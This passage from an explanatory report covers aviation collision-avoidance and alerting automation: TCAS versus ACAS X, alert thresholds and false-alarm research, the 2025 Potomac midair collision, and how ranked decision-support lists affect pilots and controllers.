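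Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which the risk of a mid-air collision is about 8 times lower if one aircraft has TCAS, and about 62 times lower if both have it and both crews respond. The calculated risk therefore depends heavily on what the other aircraft does.

### ACAS X

TCAS consists of many if-then rules applied to straight-line projections. According to Katz and colleagues, changing any rule can affect both collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to foresee, so even small revisions need long analysis. The FAA began supporting a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), at the start of the 2010s. Its designers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer calculates the best advisory for every situation in advance.

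ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS on airliners, issues vertical advisories. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes ACAS Xu and sXu for unmanned aircraft, which can also advise turns because these aircraft often climb poorly, and ACAS Xr, then in development for helicopters and air taxis.

For vertical advisories, the system describes an encounter with five variables: the altitude difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until horizontal separation is lost, and the advisory already in force. In the motion model, the intruder's vertical acceleration varies randomly around zero, and the pilot's response time is also random. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

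The computer uses a method called dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 10. The computer first calculates the penalties for 20 seconds before closest approach.

| The other aircraft, 20 seconds out | Expected cost of staying silent | Expected cost of advising a climb |
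|---|---|---|
| Has drifted away in altitude | 0.1% × 1,000 = 1 | 10 |
| Is still at the same altitude | 30% × 1,000 = 300 | 2% × 1,000 + 10 = 30 |

The best choice is silence in the top row, at a cost of 1, and a climb in the bottom row, at a cost of 30. Now the computer steps back to 30 seconds out, with the aircraft at the same altitude. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft will drift away in the next ten seconds. Waiting then costs 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 30 = 9.7. Issuing a climb advisory now costs 15, with 10 for the advisory and 5 for the remaining 0.5% collision risk, so waiting is better. If the chance of drifting away were only 50%, waiting would cost 15.5, and the computer would issue the advisory immediately.

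The real calculation repeats this for every combination of the five numbers on a fine grid. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories, plus "clear of conflict". The resulting table stores a value for each advisory in each situation, so the computer only has to look up values in flight.

ACAS X looks up several possible states at a time because the tracker cannot determine exactly where the other aircraft is. It averages their values, weighted by the probability of each state, whereas TCAS works from a single best estimate. In the toy example, suppose the tracker gives 80% probability to a state where the penalty is 9.7 for waiting and 15 for advising, and 20% to a more dangerous state where the penalties are 60 and 18. The averages are 19.8 for waiting and 15.6 for advising, so the pilot gets an advisory even though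 waiting has the lower penalty in the most likely state.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that, on large sets of simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS version 7.1, depending on the set. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The paper also reports that ACAS Xa issued fewer alerts.

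These good results depend on how well the simulated encounters match real traffic. The designers also spent 15 months adjusting the costs through repeated simulation, so some of the gain may come from fitting the system closely to the encounter models. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped to design ACAS X, describe 279 scripted encounters in test flights and a nine-month trial across the United States, which revealed that the traffic advisories and the tracker needed changes. Flights on that scale can show whether pilots find the alerts acceptable, but cannot measure a collision rate.

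The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, it was expected to come into wide use in the near future. Seven years later, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that regulators require, although by then ACAS Xa had standards and an FAA order that lets manufacturers build it. Aircraft with either system will fly in the same airspace for a long time, so ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS.

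### Terrain and rockets

Terrain warning applies the same projection to a fixed obstacle. The earliest systems used a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, so it gives little warning of a cliff ahead. Newer systems get the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, project its path forward, and compare the projected height with stored terrain elevations along that path.

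For example, an aircraft in level flight at 5,000 feet and 240 knots covers 4 nautical miles a minute. If there is a 5,300-foot ridge in the stored terrain data 3 nautical miles ahead, the aircraft will reach it in 45 seconds. To clear it by 500 feet, the aircraft must climb 800 feet, which takes 32 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute. The climb must therefore begin within 13 seconds.

To predict a collision with terrain, the system has to assume something about the pilot's intentions. Pilots descend towards the ground deliberately when they land, so designers also store the positions of runways and require less clearance near them. The projection also depends on knowing the aircraft's position accurately. If someone jams or falsifies the satellite signal, the computer may compare the path with the wrong piece of ground. The National Research Council notes that the early ground proximity warning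 system gave so many false alarms that pilots learned to mistrust it.

Rocket defence predicts where a projectile will land. Israel's Iron Dome is the best-known system that does this, and it withholds its interceptors from rockets heading for empty ground. Once the motor of an unguided rocket has burned out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of its path. Without air resistance, the time until impact is

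t = (w + √(w² + 2gh)) / g

where h is the height, w the upward speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. The impact point lies t times the horizontal speed further on. Take a rocket at 3,000 metres, still rising at 100 metres a second and moving forward at 300 metres a second. It will land in about 37 seconds, roughly 11.1 kilometres ahead.

If the radar's estimate of upward speed is off by 10 metres a second, the predicted impact point moves by about 430 metres, which could shift it from a field to a street. Designers therefore need a margin around each defended area, whose width determines how many harmless rockets the battery fires at and how many dangerous ones it lets through. Further tracking reduces the error but leaves less time to intercept the rocket.

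The prediction's accuracy depends on the object being unpowered and unguided. A missile that can steer may appear to be heading for open country and then turn, so its predicted impact point is unreliable.

### What a turn or a climb does to the prediction

In the head-on encounter, the aircraft are 6 miles apart and will collide in 36 seconds. If one of them turns 30 degrees at that moment (instantly, to keep the arithmetic simple), the closest approach is still 36 seconds away, but the miss distance goes from zero to about 1.6 miles. Modified tau rises only from 34.8 to 37.3 seconds and is back under the threshold within three seconds. Unless the filter for horizontal miss distance detects the change, the crews may get an advisory against an aircraft that has already turned away.

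A turn can also create a collision. If one of the two turboprops that were due to miss by 2 miles turns 37 degrees towards the other, they will collide in 40 seconds. The range and closing speed are the same just after the turn as just before it, so tau is also the same. A difference appears only over the following seconds, because the closing speed stays constant on the collision course but would have fallen on the original course.

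Altitude changes cause similar trouble. Suppose TCAS issues a climb advisory to one crew in the head-on encounter. With the standard response, they gain about 700 feet before the aircraft pass, more than the 600-foot target. If the other aircraft has no TCAS and its pilot starts an identical climb at the same moment, the separation is zero. TCAS can then order a faster climb or reverse the advisory, but the crew has less time to respond. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that version 7.1 added reversal logic for intruders whose movements defeat the original advisory.

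An airliner may be climbing at 2,500 feet a minute, under instructions from its controller to level off 1,000 feet below another. Vertical tau reaches 35 seconds when the gap is about 1,460 feet, 11 seconds before the climbing aircraft levels off. If the range test has also passed, a straight-line projection carries that aircraft through the other's altitude. The radio replies don't include its crew's plan to level off. In such cases, Version 7.0 gave TCAS on the level aircraft more time to detect whether the other was levelling off before issuing an advisory.

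The usual remedy is to repeat the projection often. Melega (2014), in *Autonomous Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, recalculates straight-line paths once a second to detect changes of course. This works if the change comes early enough, because the system can detect a turn only after it has begun.

*Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) acknowledges that projections from the current state miss conflicts that arise from planned manoeuvres. It suggests that each aircraft should also check its planned velocity, and should not turn, climb or change speed if that would create a conflict. Each aircraft already has its own plan, so it does not need to infer the intentions of others. Because the method depends on every aircraft following this rule, it would be easier to arrange among drones with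 common software than among airliners, light aircraft and helicopters, and it would be useless against an enemy.

The study also shows that measurement errors matter even when all aircraft fly straight. If a conflict is due to begin exactly at the system's look-ahead limit, a single check has a less than 50% chance of detecting it. Repeated checks raise the chance as the aircraft get closer, but each later check leaves less time to act.

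ACAS X handles intent better than a straight-line projection does because it weighs many possible futures. But its model centres accelerations on zero, so it treats the other pilot as equally likely to pitch up or down, even when a controller has just ordered that pilot to descend. At Überlingen, one crew obeyed such an order against its TCAS advisory, and Katz and colleagues count TCAS's rigid assumptions about behaviour among the factors in the collision. The ACAS X table gives some weight to unexpected manoeuvres, but it has no entry for the controller's instructions.

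### Disbelieving an assessment

An operator would have good reason to override a prediction if they had information the computer lacks, such as an instruction heard on the radio or the sight of the other aircraft banking. But the operator must also know what the prediction is and the assumptions behind it, and a cockpit traffic display gives little of this. It shows the other aircraft's approximate position, its relative altitude and whether it is climbing or descending, but not the closing speed, tau or the predicted miss distance.

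Pilots therefore tend to judge by distance, which they can see. The National Research Council describes a simulator study by Pritchett and Hansman in which pilots on parallel approaches failed to follow many advisories. Pritchett and Hansman attributed this to the pilots judging separation by distance while the system used time. The two measures can differ widely. In the head-on and overtaking encounters, an aircraft 1.5 miles away looks much more threatening than one 6 miles away, yet TCAS issues its advisory against the distant one first. Controllers face the same mismatch because their separation rules are in miles and feet. An FAA briefing points out that an advisory does not necessarily mean aircraft have broken those rules or nearly collided.

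To have good reason to doubt an assessment, a pilot would need to see the predicted paths, the time and distance of the closest approach, and how uncertain they are. The most useful addition would be the prediction's most important assumption, such as "assumes traffic continues its climb", which a pilot who has heard the other crew's instruction to level off could check in a second or two. Similarly, a rocket-defence crew would need to see the predicted impact area drawn as a zone instead of a point, the edge of the defended area, and a warning if the object's path no longer fits that of an unguided rocket.

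An alert based on thresholds is fairly easy to explain. "Less than 35 seconds away and within 700 feet" is a complete reason for a TCAS alert, and a person given those two numbers can dispute either one. In the toy version of ACAS X, the reason is that 15.6 is less than 19.8. Those figures combine the probabilities of many future movements, the designers' judgment of how bad a needless alert is, and uncertainty about the other aircraft's position. No single fact in the encounter accounts for the result, so the pilot may have nothing specific to dispute.

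The absence of an advisory is also harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues show a simplified advisory table with two regions where the best action is to do nothing even though the aircraft are on course to meet. In one, the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and still some distance away, so it is better to wait until it becomes clear which aircraft will be higher. In the other, the collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it. A pilot would hear no advisory in either case, just as in an encounter with no danger.

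ACAS X and TCAS differ less than the 35-second rule suggests. That rule explains why a TCAS advisory appears, but the choice of direction, strength and reversal depends on many special cases that few pilots could recite. The ACAS X table is easier for engineers to examine than such rules. They can plot it, search it for bad advice and use formal methods to prove that it behaves correctly under stated assumptions. These checks happen before the flight and help the people who approve the system, but a pilot with a few seconds to decide gets the same short instruction from either system.

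## When should an alert sound, and why are some ignored?

A collision-avoidance computer calculates a number, such as the time to closest approach, and designers must choose the value at which an alert sounds. As with the filters for radar and images, a setting that catches more dangers also alerts the operator to more harmless encounters. Operators usually override an alert by doing nothing, so an observer cannot tell whether they have judged the alert and rejected it or have stopped listening.

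### One threshold, two kinds of error

Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Suppose a system gives every encounter a danger score. Harmless encounters average 0 and dangerous ones 4.65, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is the system's sensitivity, written d′. If the alert sounds at any score above 2.33, it catches 99% of dangerous encounters and sounds for 1% of harmless ones.

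Those figures look excellent until you count the encounters. Out of 10,000, suppose only 10 are truly dangerous:

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of alerts that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

The system classifies 99% of encounters correctly, yet about ten of every eleven alerts are false. A system that never sounded would be correct 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance when danger is rare. Moving the alert threshold greatly changes the share of alerts that are real.

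| Alert sounds above | Harmless encounters that set it off | Dangerous encounters missed, per 1,000 | Alerts in 10,000 encounters | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 1 | 510 | 2% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 59 | 19 | 49% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 175 | 9 | 89% |

No row has both fewer misses and fewer false alerts than another, because the two bell curves overlap. Only a better sensor or a better prediction model can reduce the overlap. If d′ rose from 4.65 to 5.65, a threshold of 3.09 would miss 5 dangerous encounters per 1,000 instead of 59, with no increase in false alerts.

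The same arithmetic applies to software that picks out military targets. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) treats reliability and threshold as separate properties of such systems and tests both in a drone simulator. The share of alerts that are real also depends on where the system is used. On a front line where one track in ten is hostile, 92% of the 99% detector's alerts would be correct. A crew that learned to trust it there would trust it far too much in a place where hostile tracks were much rarer.

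In theory, a designer who weighs costs as ACAS X does should sound the alert whenever

chance of danger × cost of missing it > chance of no danger × cost of a needless alert

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless alert, the alert should sound whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 0.1%, and most alerts will be false. But this rule assumes that operators respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first. Loosening the threshold from 3.09 to 2.33 raises detection from 94% to 99%, but that gain disappears if the extra false alerts lead crews to neglect one true alert in 20.

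### Alerts that are correct but unneeded

A false alert reports a condition that doesn't exist, as when a tracking error makes two separating aircraft appear to converge. A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rule but is one the operator doesn't need, such as a warning about a climbing airliner whose controller has already told it to level off. A better radar would remove the false alert but not the nuisance alert. Researchers don't always distinguish the two, which makes published rates hard to compare.

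Controllers' radar displays give a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) studied how controllers respond to these alerts. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the study's data included 607 conflict alerts from 5 en route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. In the terminal facilities, 44% of the alerts got no response. Many were so brief that the controller had already solved the problem or it had resolved itself, and none of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error. When controllers did act, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

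*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 44% of these alerts in terminal facilities and 62% in en route centres were nuisance alerts. The NTSB gives 81–87%, seemingly because it uses a different definition. Adding the alerts that came after the controller had acted to those that got no response gives about 82% for terminal facilities and 87% for en route centres. An alert that comes after the controller has acted may be reassuring, but it still interrupts whatever the controller is doing.

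### Asking for attention before action

Designers can make a needless alert less disruptive by requiring less of the crew in response. TCAS does this with its traffic advisory, which comes before any resolution advisory and requires the crew only to look for the other aircraft. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB, notes that pilots are instructed not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, but to obey a resolution advisory at once. A needless traffic advisory therefore takes only a few seconds of attention, yet in field trials cited by the NTSB, traffic alerts made a pilot's visual search eight times as effective.

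The controllers' conflict alert has only one tier. Three algorithms run side by side: one projects straight paths, one looks for manoeuvres, and one checks how close the aircraft are now. Whichever one triggers the alert, the controller hears the same sound and sees the same flashing "CA", and has to work out how urgent it is.

### How reliable must an aid be?

In a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon analyzed 35 data points comparing people's performance with and without an imperfect diagnostic aid. Performance rose with the aid's reliability in roughly a straight line. At a reliability of about 0.70 the aid made no difference, and below that people did worse than with no aid. The effect was stronger when workload was high.

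Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the level nearer 0.75, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35. Both figures summarise scattered results from different tasks, so a designer shouldn't treat either as a pass mark. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that a bad aid does harm because people may keep depending on it, even when they could ignore it and do better.

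People also make poor use of good aids. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgments with help from an aid whose d′ was 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time with a threshold midway between the signal and noise averages. They gained so little from it that their performance was close to the prediction of the least efficient model considered. Pairs of people combined their judgments much better than people combined theirs with the aid's.

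### Do controllers stop listening?

A "cry wolf" effect occurs when false alerts make people slower to respond to true ones, or less likely to respond at all. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real traffic, using radar data surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation.

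Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones. More such responses would be expected if false alerts had reduced the controllers' trust. They also found no link between false alerts and losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

The finding that a system with 47% false alerts did no visible harm does not contradict the synthesis's break-even reliability of 0.70. Reliability in the synthesis is the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct, including the times it rightly stays silent, while the 47% is a share of alerts only. The detector in the worked example has a reliability of 0.99, yet 91% of its alerts are false.

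Another difference is that participants in many of the laboratory studies depended on the aid while busy with a second task, whereas the controllers were watching the traffic themselves. The controllers could therefore check an alert quickly and didn't need alerts to find most conflicts. That would also explain why Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, since a pilot has a much poorer view of the surrounding traffic and must also fly the aircraft.

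The field study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect and does not prove that controllers are immune. False alert rates can also be much higher than 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, a 2024 study of West African upper airspace, reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. The paper warns of a cry wolf effect, but classifying the alerts doesn't show how controllers responded to the other two.

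### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, was about to land on runway 33 at Washington's Reagan National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to the runway's approach path, and an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It listed the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor.

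The tower's conflict alert sounded 26 seconds before impact. One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters, with 12 aircraft on his frequencies. Conflict alerts were common at this tower. In recordings from the previous half hour, they can be heard during 18 of his transmissions, although some of those transmissions caught the same continuing alert. He finished an exchange with another helicopter and then, about six seconds after the alert began, asked the Black Hawk crew whether they had the jet in sight, and they said they did. He also told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch just then, blocking most of the instruction.

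The controller did not ignore the alert, but he failed to issue a safety alert to either crew with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. In the NTSB's analysis, which its chair, Homendy (2026), presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the controller expected the helicopter to stay clear because its crew had already reported the jet in sight, and asking the crew again took less mental effort than composing a safety alert. Past nuisance alerts may have made this one seem less urgent, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The alert also didn't indicate that this conflict was worse than the others.

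The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact. It gave no direction, so the pilots had to find the helicopter on a display before they knew where to look. According to FAA guidance, pilots need about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft, decide what to do and get out of its way. That left about 6.5 seconds for the search, at night, against city lights, during a demanding turn to the runway. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

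They never got a resolution advisory. TCAS suppresses these below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The designers set these limits because aircraft waiting to take off were triggering advisories in those about to land. Many transponders can now report that an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could filter out much of this nuisance, but nobody lowered the limits. The National Research Council had warned in 1998 that switching off some TCAS alerts near runways to avoid false alarms could leave other encounters without an alert.

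For the NTSB, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment and ran at least 100 variations of each case. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and followed every resolution advisory after five seconds.

| Equipment | Risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% lower |
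| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's TCAS unchanged | More than 50% lower |

Installing ACAS Xa without changing the limits would have produced a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but no instruction to climb or descend. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing the limits.

These simulations show the benefit of lower limits in one fatal encounter, but not how many needless advisories would interrupt ordinary landings. That disruption could be substantial. The National Research Council noted reports of hard and fast landings after false advisories on approach. Near this airport, airplanes and helicopters on two of the routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025. Many of those encounters might have set off an advisory under a lower limit. Moving the helicopters away is a better remedy because it prevents collisions directly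 and removes many of the harmless encounters that can set off alerts.

The FAA took that step on 14 March 2025, when it removed the section of the helicopter route beside the airport from its charts. It also restricted use of runway 33 during certain helicopter operations. In January 2026 the NTSB made 50 further recommendations, including that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and train controllers on the new version. An FAA manager had testified that available software could vary an alert's colour or sound according to the algorithm that triggered it. This would only partly meet the recommendation, because the algorithm is only a rough guide to severity.

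For the cockpit, the NTSB proposed lower limits for ACAS Xa and symbols on existing TCAS units to show which way traffic is heading, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), an article from the pilots' union ALPA. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, at the top of the list. The NTSB calculated that a display using ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

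Airlines may take years to adopt ACAS Xa. When the NTSB finished its report, no airline was using it. Boeing and Airbus had refused to install it until European regulators recognised it, which they did in March 2025.

### Justified disregard, lost trust and silence

An operator who checks an alert against other evidence and finds no danger is right to disregard it. An operator who no longer checks has lost trust in the alerts. Even when 91% of the detector's alerts are false, each one is worth checking, because it raises the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11. Counting unanswered alerts can't show whether operators checked them first. Wickens and colleagues used a better test, measuring whether responses to true alerts get slower or rarer as false ones increase.

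Operators have less reason to question the same detector's silence than its alerts. When it stays quiet, the chance that an encounter is dangerous is about 1 in 99,000. An operator who checked every silent encounter would almost never find anything and would have less time for other work. It is therefore reasonable to stop checking, especially if the detector is very good. But an operator who stops checking has no way to catch the rare miss, just as they cannot see a radar return that a filter has deleted.

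In 1998 the National Research Council found no evidence of complacency among pilots using TCAS, and suggested that the system's frequent false alarms might have prevented it. The council advised designers to add safeguards against overtrust whenever they made a large improvement to the algorithms.

Operators also need to know when a system is suppressing alerts, because silence then doesn't mean they are safe. The jet's display shows "TA ONLY" when TCAS is suppressing resolution advisories, but when investigators asked five PSA pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving them, only one knew. A pilot who doesn't know the limit could hear a traffic advisory, wait for an instruction that never comes, and conclude that the danger has passed.

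## What changes when the system lists or ranks options?

An alert points to a problem and leaves the response to the operator. At levels 2 to 4 of the ten-level scale, the computer also lists, shortlists or recommends responses. The operator still chooses, but usually from options the software has put together.

### How software builds and orders a list

Suppose a flight has to divert, and a planning tool offers the crew a list of airports. The tool works in five steps.

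1. Generate. It finds every airport within range of the remaining fuel. Say there are nine.
2. Remove. It deletes any airport that breaks a fixed rule, such as a minimum runway length. Three are left.
3. Score. It gives each remaining airport a cost.
4. Sort. It puts the lowest cost first.
5. Cut. It displays only the top of the list.

The scoring formula, or cost function, could be very simple:

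cost = minutes to landing + w × crosswind in knots

The weight w is how many extra minutes of flight the designer considers as bad as one more knot of crosswind. The three airports below are invented.

| Airport | Minutes to landing | Crosswind | Cost if w = 0.5 | Cost if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 15 | 25 knots | 27.5 | 90 |
| Brook | 30 | 17 knots | 38.5 | 81 |
| Calder | 40 | 5 knots | 42.5 | 55 |

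Raising the weight from 0.5 to 3 reverses the order from Ashby, Brook, Calder to Calder, Brook, Ashby, although the airports and the wind are the same. A crew that sees only the order can't tell that it depends on a number someone chose before the flight.

Brook comes second both times, and no weight would put it first, so a tool that recommends a single airport will never recommend Brook. An airport 30 minutes away would need a crosswind below 13 knots to come first at even one weight.

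Suppose the flight is diverting because a passenger is having a heart attack, and only Brook has a suitable hospital nearby. The formula has no term for hospitals, so they can't affect the order. A crew that thinks of the hospital can easily pick Brook from a list of two or three. If the screen shows only Ashby, the crew also has to remember that Brook exists.

The removal step can do more damage than a bad weight. A fixed crosswind limit of 20 knots would remove Ashby, but a captain with a fire on board might accept the crosswind to land 15 minutes sooner. A fixed rule works like an infinite weight because no other advantage can make up for breaking it. The crew has no sign that Ashby was a candidate unless the display also lists what the software removed.

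### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when a flight-planning tool leaves out something important. They gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, four simulated flights with bad weather ahead. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the tool.

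In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map leg by leg, and the computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. The request version added a tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and precipitation. The automatic version had both tools and also proposed a route as soon as the case opened, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

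The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The automatic version proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so the chance of the gap closing didn't count against the route. Its strict limits also ruled out a better western route, which had some turbulence. If a pilot relaxed both limits to "light", the computer proposed the western route.

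One of the ten pilots using the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three using the request version and four using the automatic version. The groups are too small to conclude much from these differences. If five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have chosen the eastern route with either version, dividing them at random would produce a gap at least as wide as one to four about 30% of the time.

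The pilots' reasoning, which they spoke aloud as they worked, is more informative. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch. Several drew a western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes near the end. They then fell back on the computer's route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots did check alternatives but treated the suggestion as the default, so Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

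The first case gives stronger statistical evidence that the tool changed how pilots thought. The computer's route was reasonable, though it passed fairly close to a storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer chose it, while only two of the ten sketchers did. Six sketchers flew further from the storm. To draw each leg, they had to zoom in on the point where the route turned past the storm, and there they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The tool spared the other pilots this tedious work, and most of them looked at the route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed clear of the weather and the uncertainty was harder to see.

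The tool did help in the second case, where the route north of a storm had tailwinds and the route south had headwinds. Of the 20 pilots with the search function, 19 went north. Four of the ten pilots who sketched routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers never looked at the wind map. In the third case, sketchers also made bad choices. The one who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion, and another drew a detour around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

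Layton and colleagues propose that the computer display the best route of each kind, for example one north of a storm and one south, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. But they warn that pilots may fixate on the routes it displays and miss a better one.

### Describing the problem or prescribing the response

A designer can also stop before the selection stage and use the computer only to describe the situation. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two approaches in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), a simulator study of ice on aircraft. Ice on the wing can cause a stall, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Ice on the tailplane can also make the nose drop, but the pilot then has to pull back. The correct response to one problem can make the other worse.

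Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots, in three groups of nine, fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. The researchers made the displays wrong on some approaches. Pilots with either display did better than the unaided group when the display was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information was especially harmful with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

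A pilot who reads "tailplane ice" can compare that with how the aircraft is handling, but one who reads "pull back" must first work out the diagnosis behind the instruction and has very little time to do it. Still, when the status display was wrong, its users also did worse than pilots with no aid, because a false description can mislead a pilot too.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared lists of different lengths in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants did a "sensor-to-shooter" task, quickly deciding which friendly unit should fire on which enemy target. One form of support gave relevant information, such as distances between units, and left the comparison to the participants. The other three gave a full list of possible pairings, a short list of the best ones, or a single recommendation. The support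 was correct in either 60% or 80% of cases.

All four forms sped up decisions when they were correct. When the 80% reliable support was wrong, accuracy fell more with any of the three kinds of decision support than with information alone. This was true even of the full list, which presumably still contained the right answer. Keeping every option on the screen doesn't make people compare them if the order already suggests an answer.

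At 60% reliability, information support and decision support both reduced accuracy when they were wrong. Giving people information alone was therefore better only with the more reliable aid, which designers would also be more likely to put into service. The study had only 18 participants and used a simplified task, so it can't establish how large the effect would be in a real command post. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pools studies of this kind and offers evidence on which stage of automation most harms operators' performance.

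### Redirecting missiles in flight

The Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile can wait over an area and receive a new target in flight. When an urgent target appears, an operator has to decide which missile to send. Software can rule out the missiles that can't arrive in time and rank the rest. The ranking also has to account for the effect of abandoning each missile's original target, since the nearest missile may be the only one assigned to a more important target.

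Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argues in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has given them a solution they accept as correct. She argues that time pressure makes this worse.

Cummings and Guerlain measured operator workload in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In their simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance is likely to drop once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

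The experiment tested how many missiles one person could handle, so it does not show how a ranked list affects the choice. It does suggest a limit on relying on operators to check such a list, because an operator with 16 missiles most needs software to narrow the options and has the least time to check that it did so correctly.

### Rejecting a good suggestion

In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) had 16 air traffic controllers solve conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. The controllers later saw disguised repeats of the same conflicts, with advisories that seemed to come from a computer. Some advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, while others used a colleague's different one.

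The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', and responded to them faster, but they still rejected some of their own. This looks like algorithm aversion, since they had earlier judged the same manoeuvres good enough to use. But controllers may simply be inconsistent, and would sometimes have chosen a different solution on a second attempt even without an advisory. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the rejection rate with how often controllers change their solutions when no advisory is shown.

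Many designers have nevertheless concluded that automation should work in ways that controllers recognise. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, write that controllers are reluctant to accept decision aids, but accept them more readily when the aids use simple rules that mimic controllers' own methods. In an experiment described in De Rooij's *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), controllers could choose which flights to hand over to a computer. The display suggested suitable flights, but the controllers mostly ignored the suggestions.

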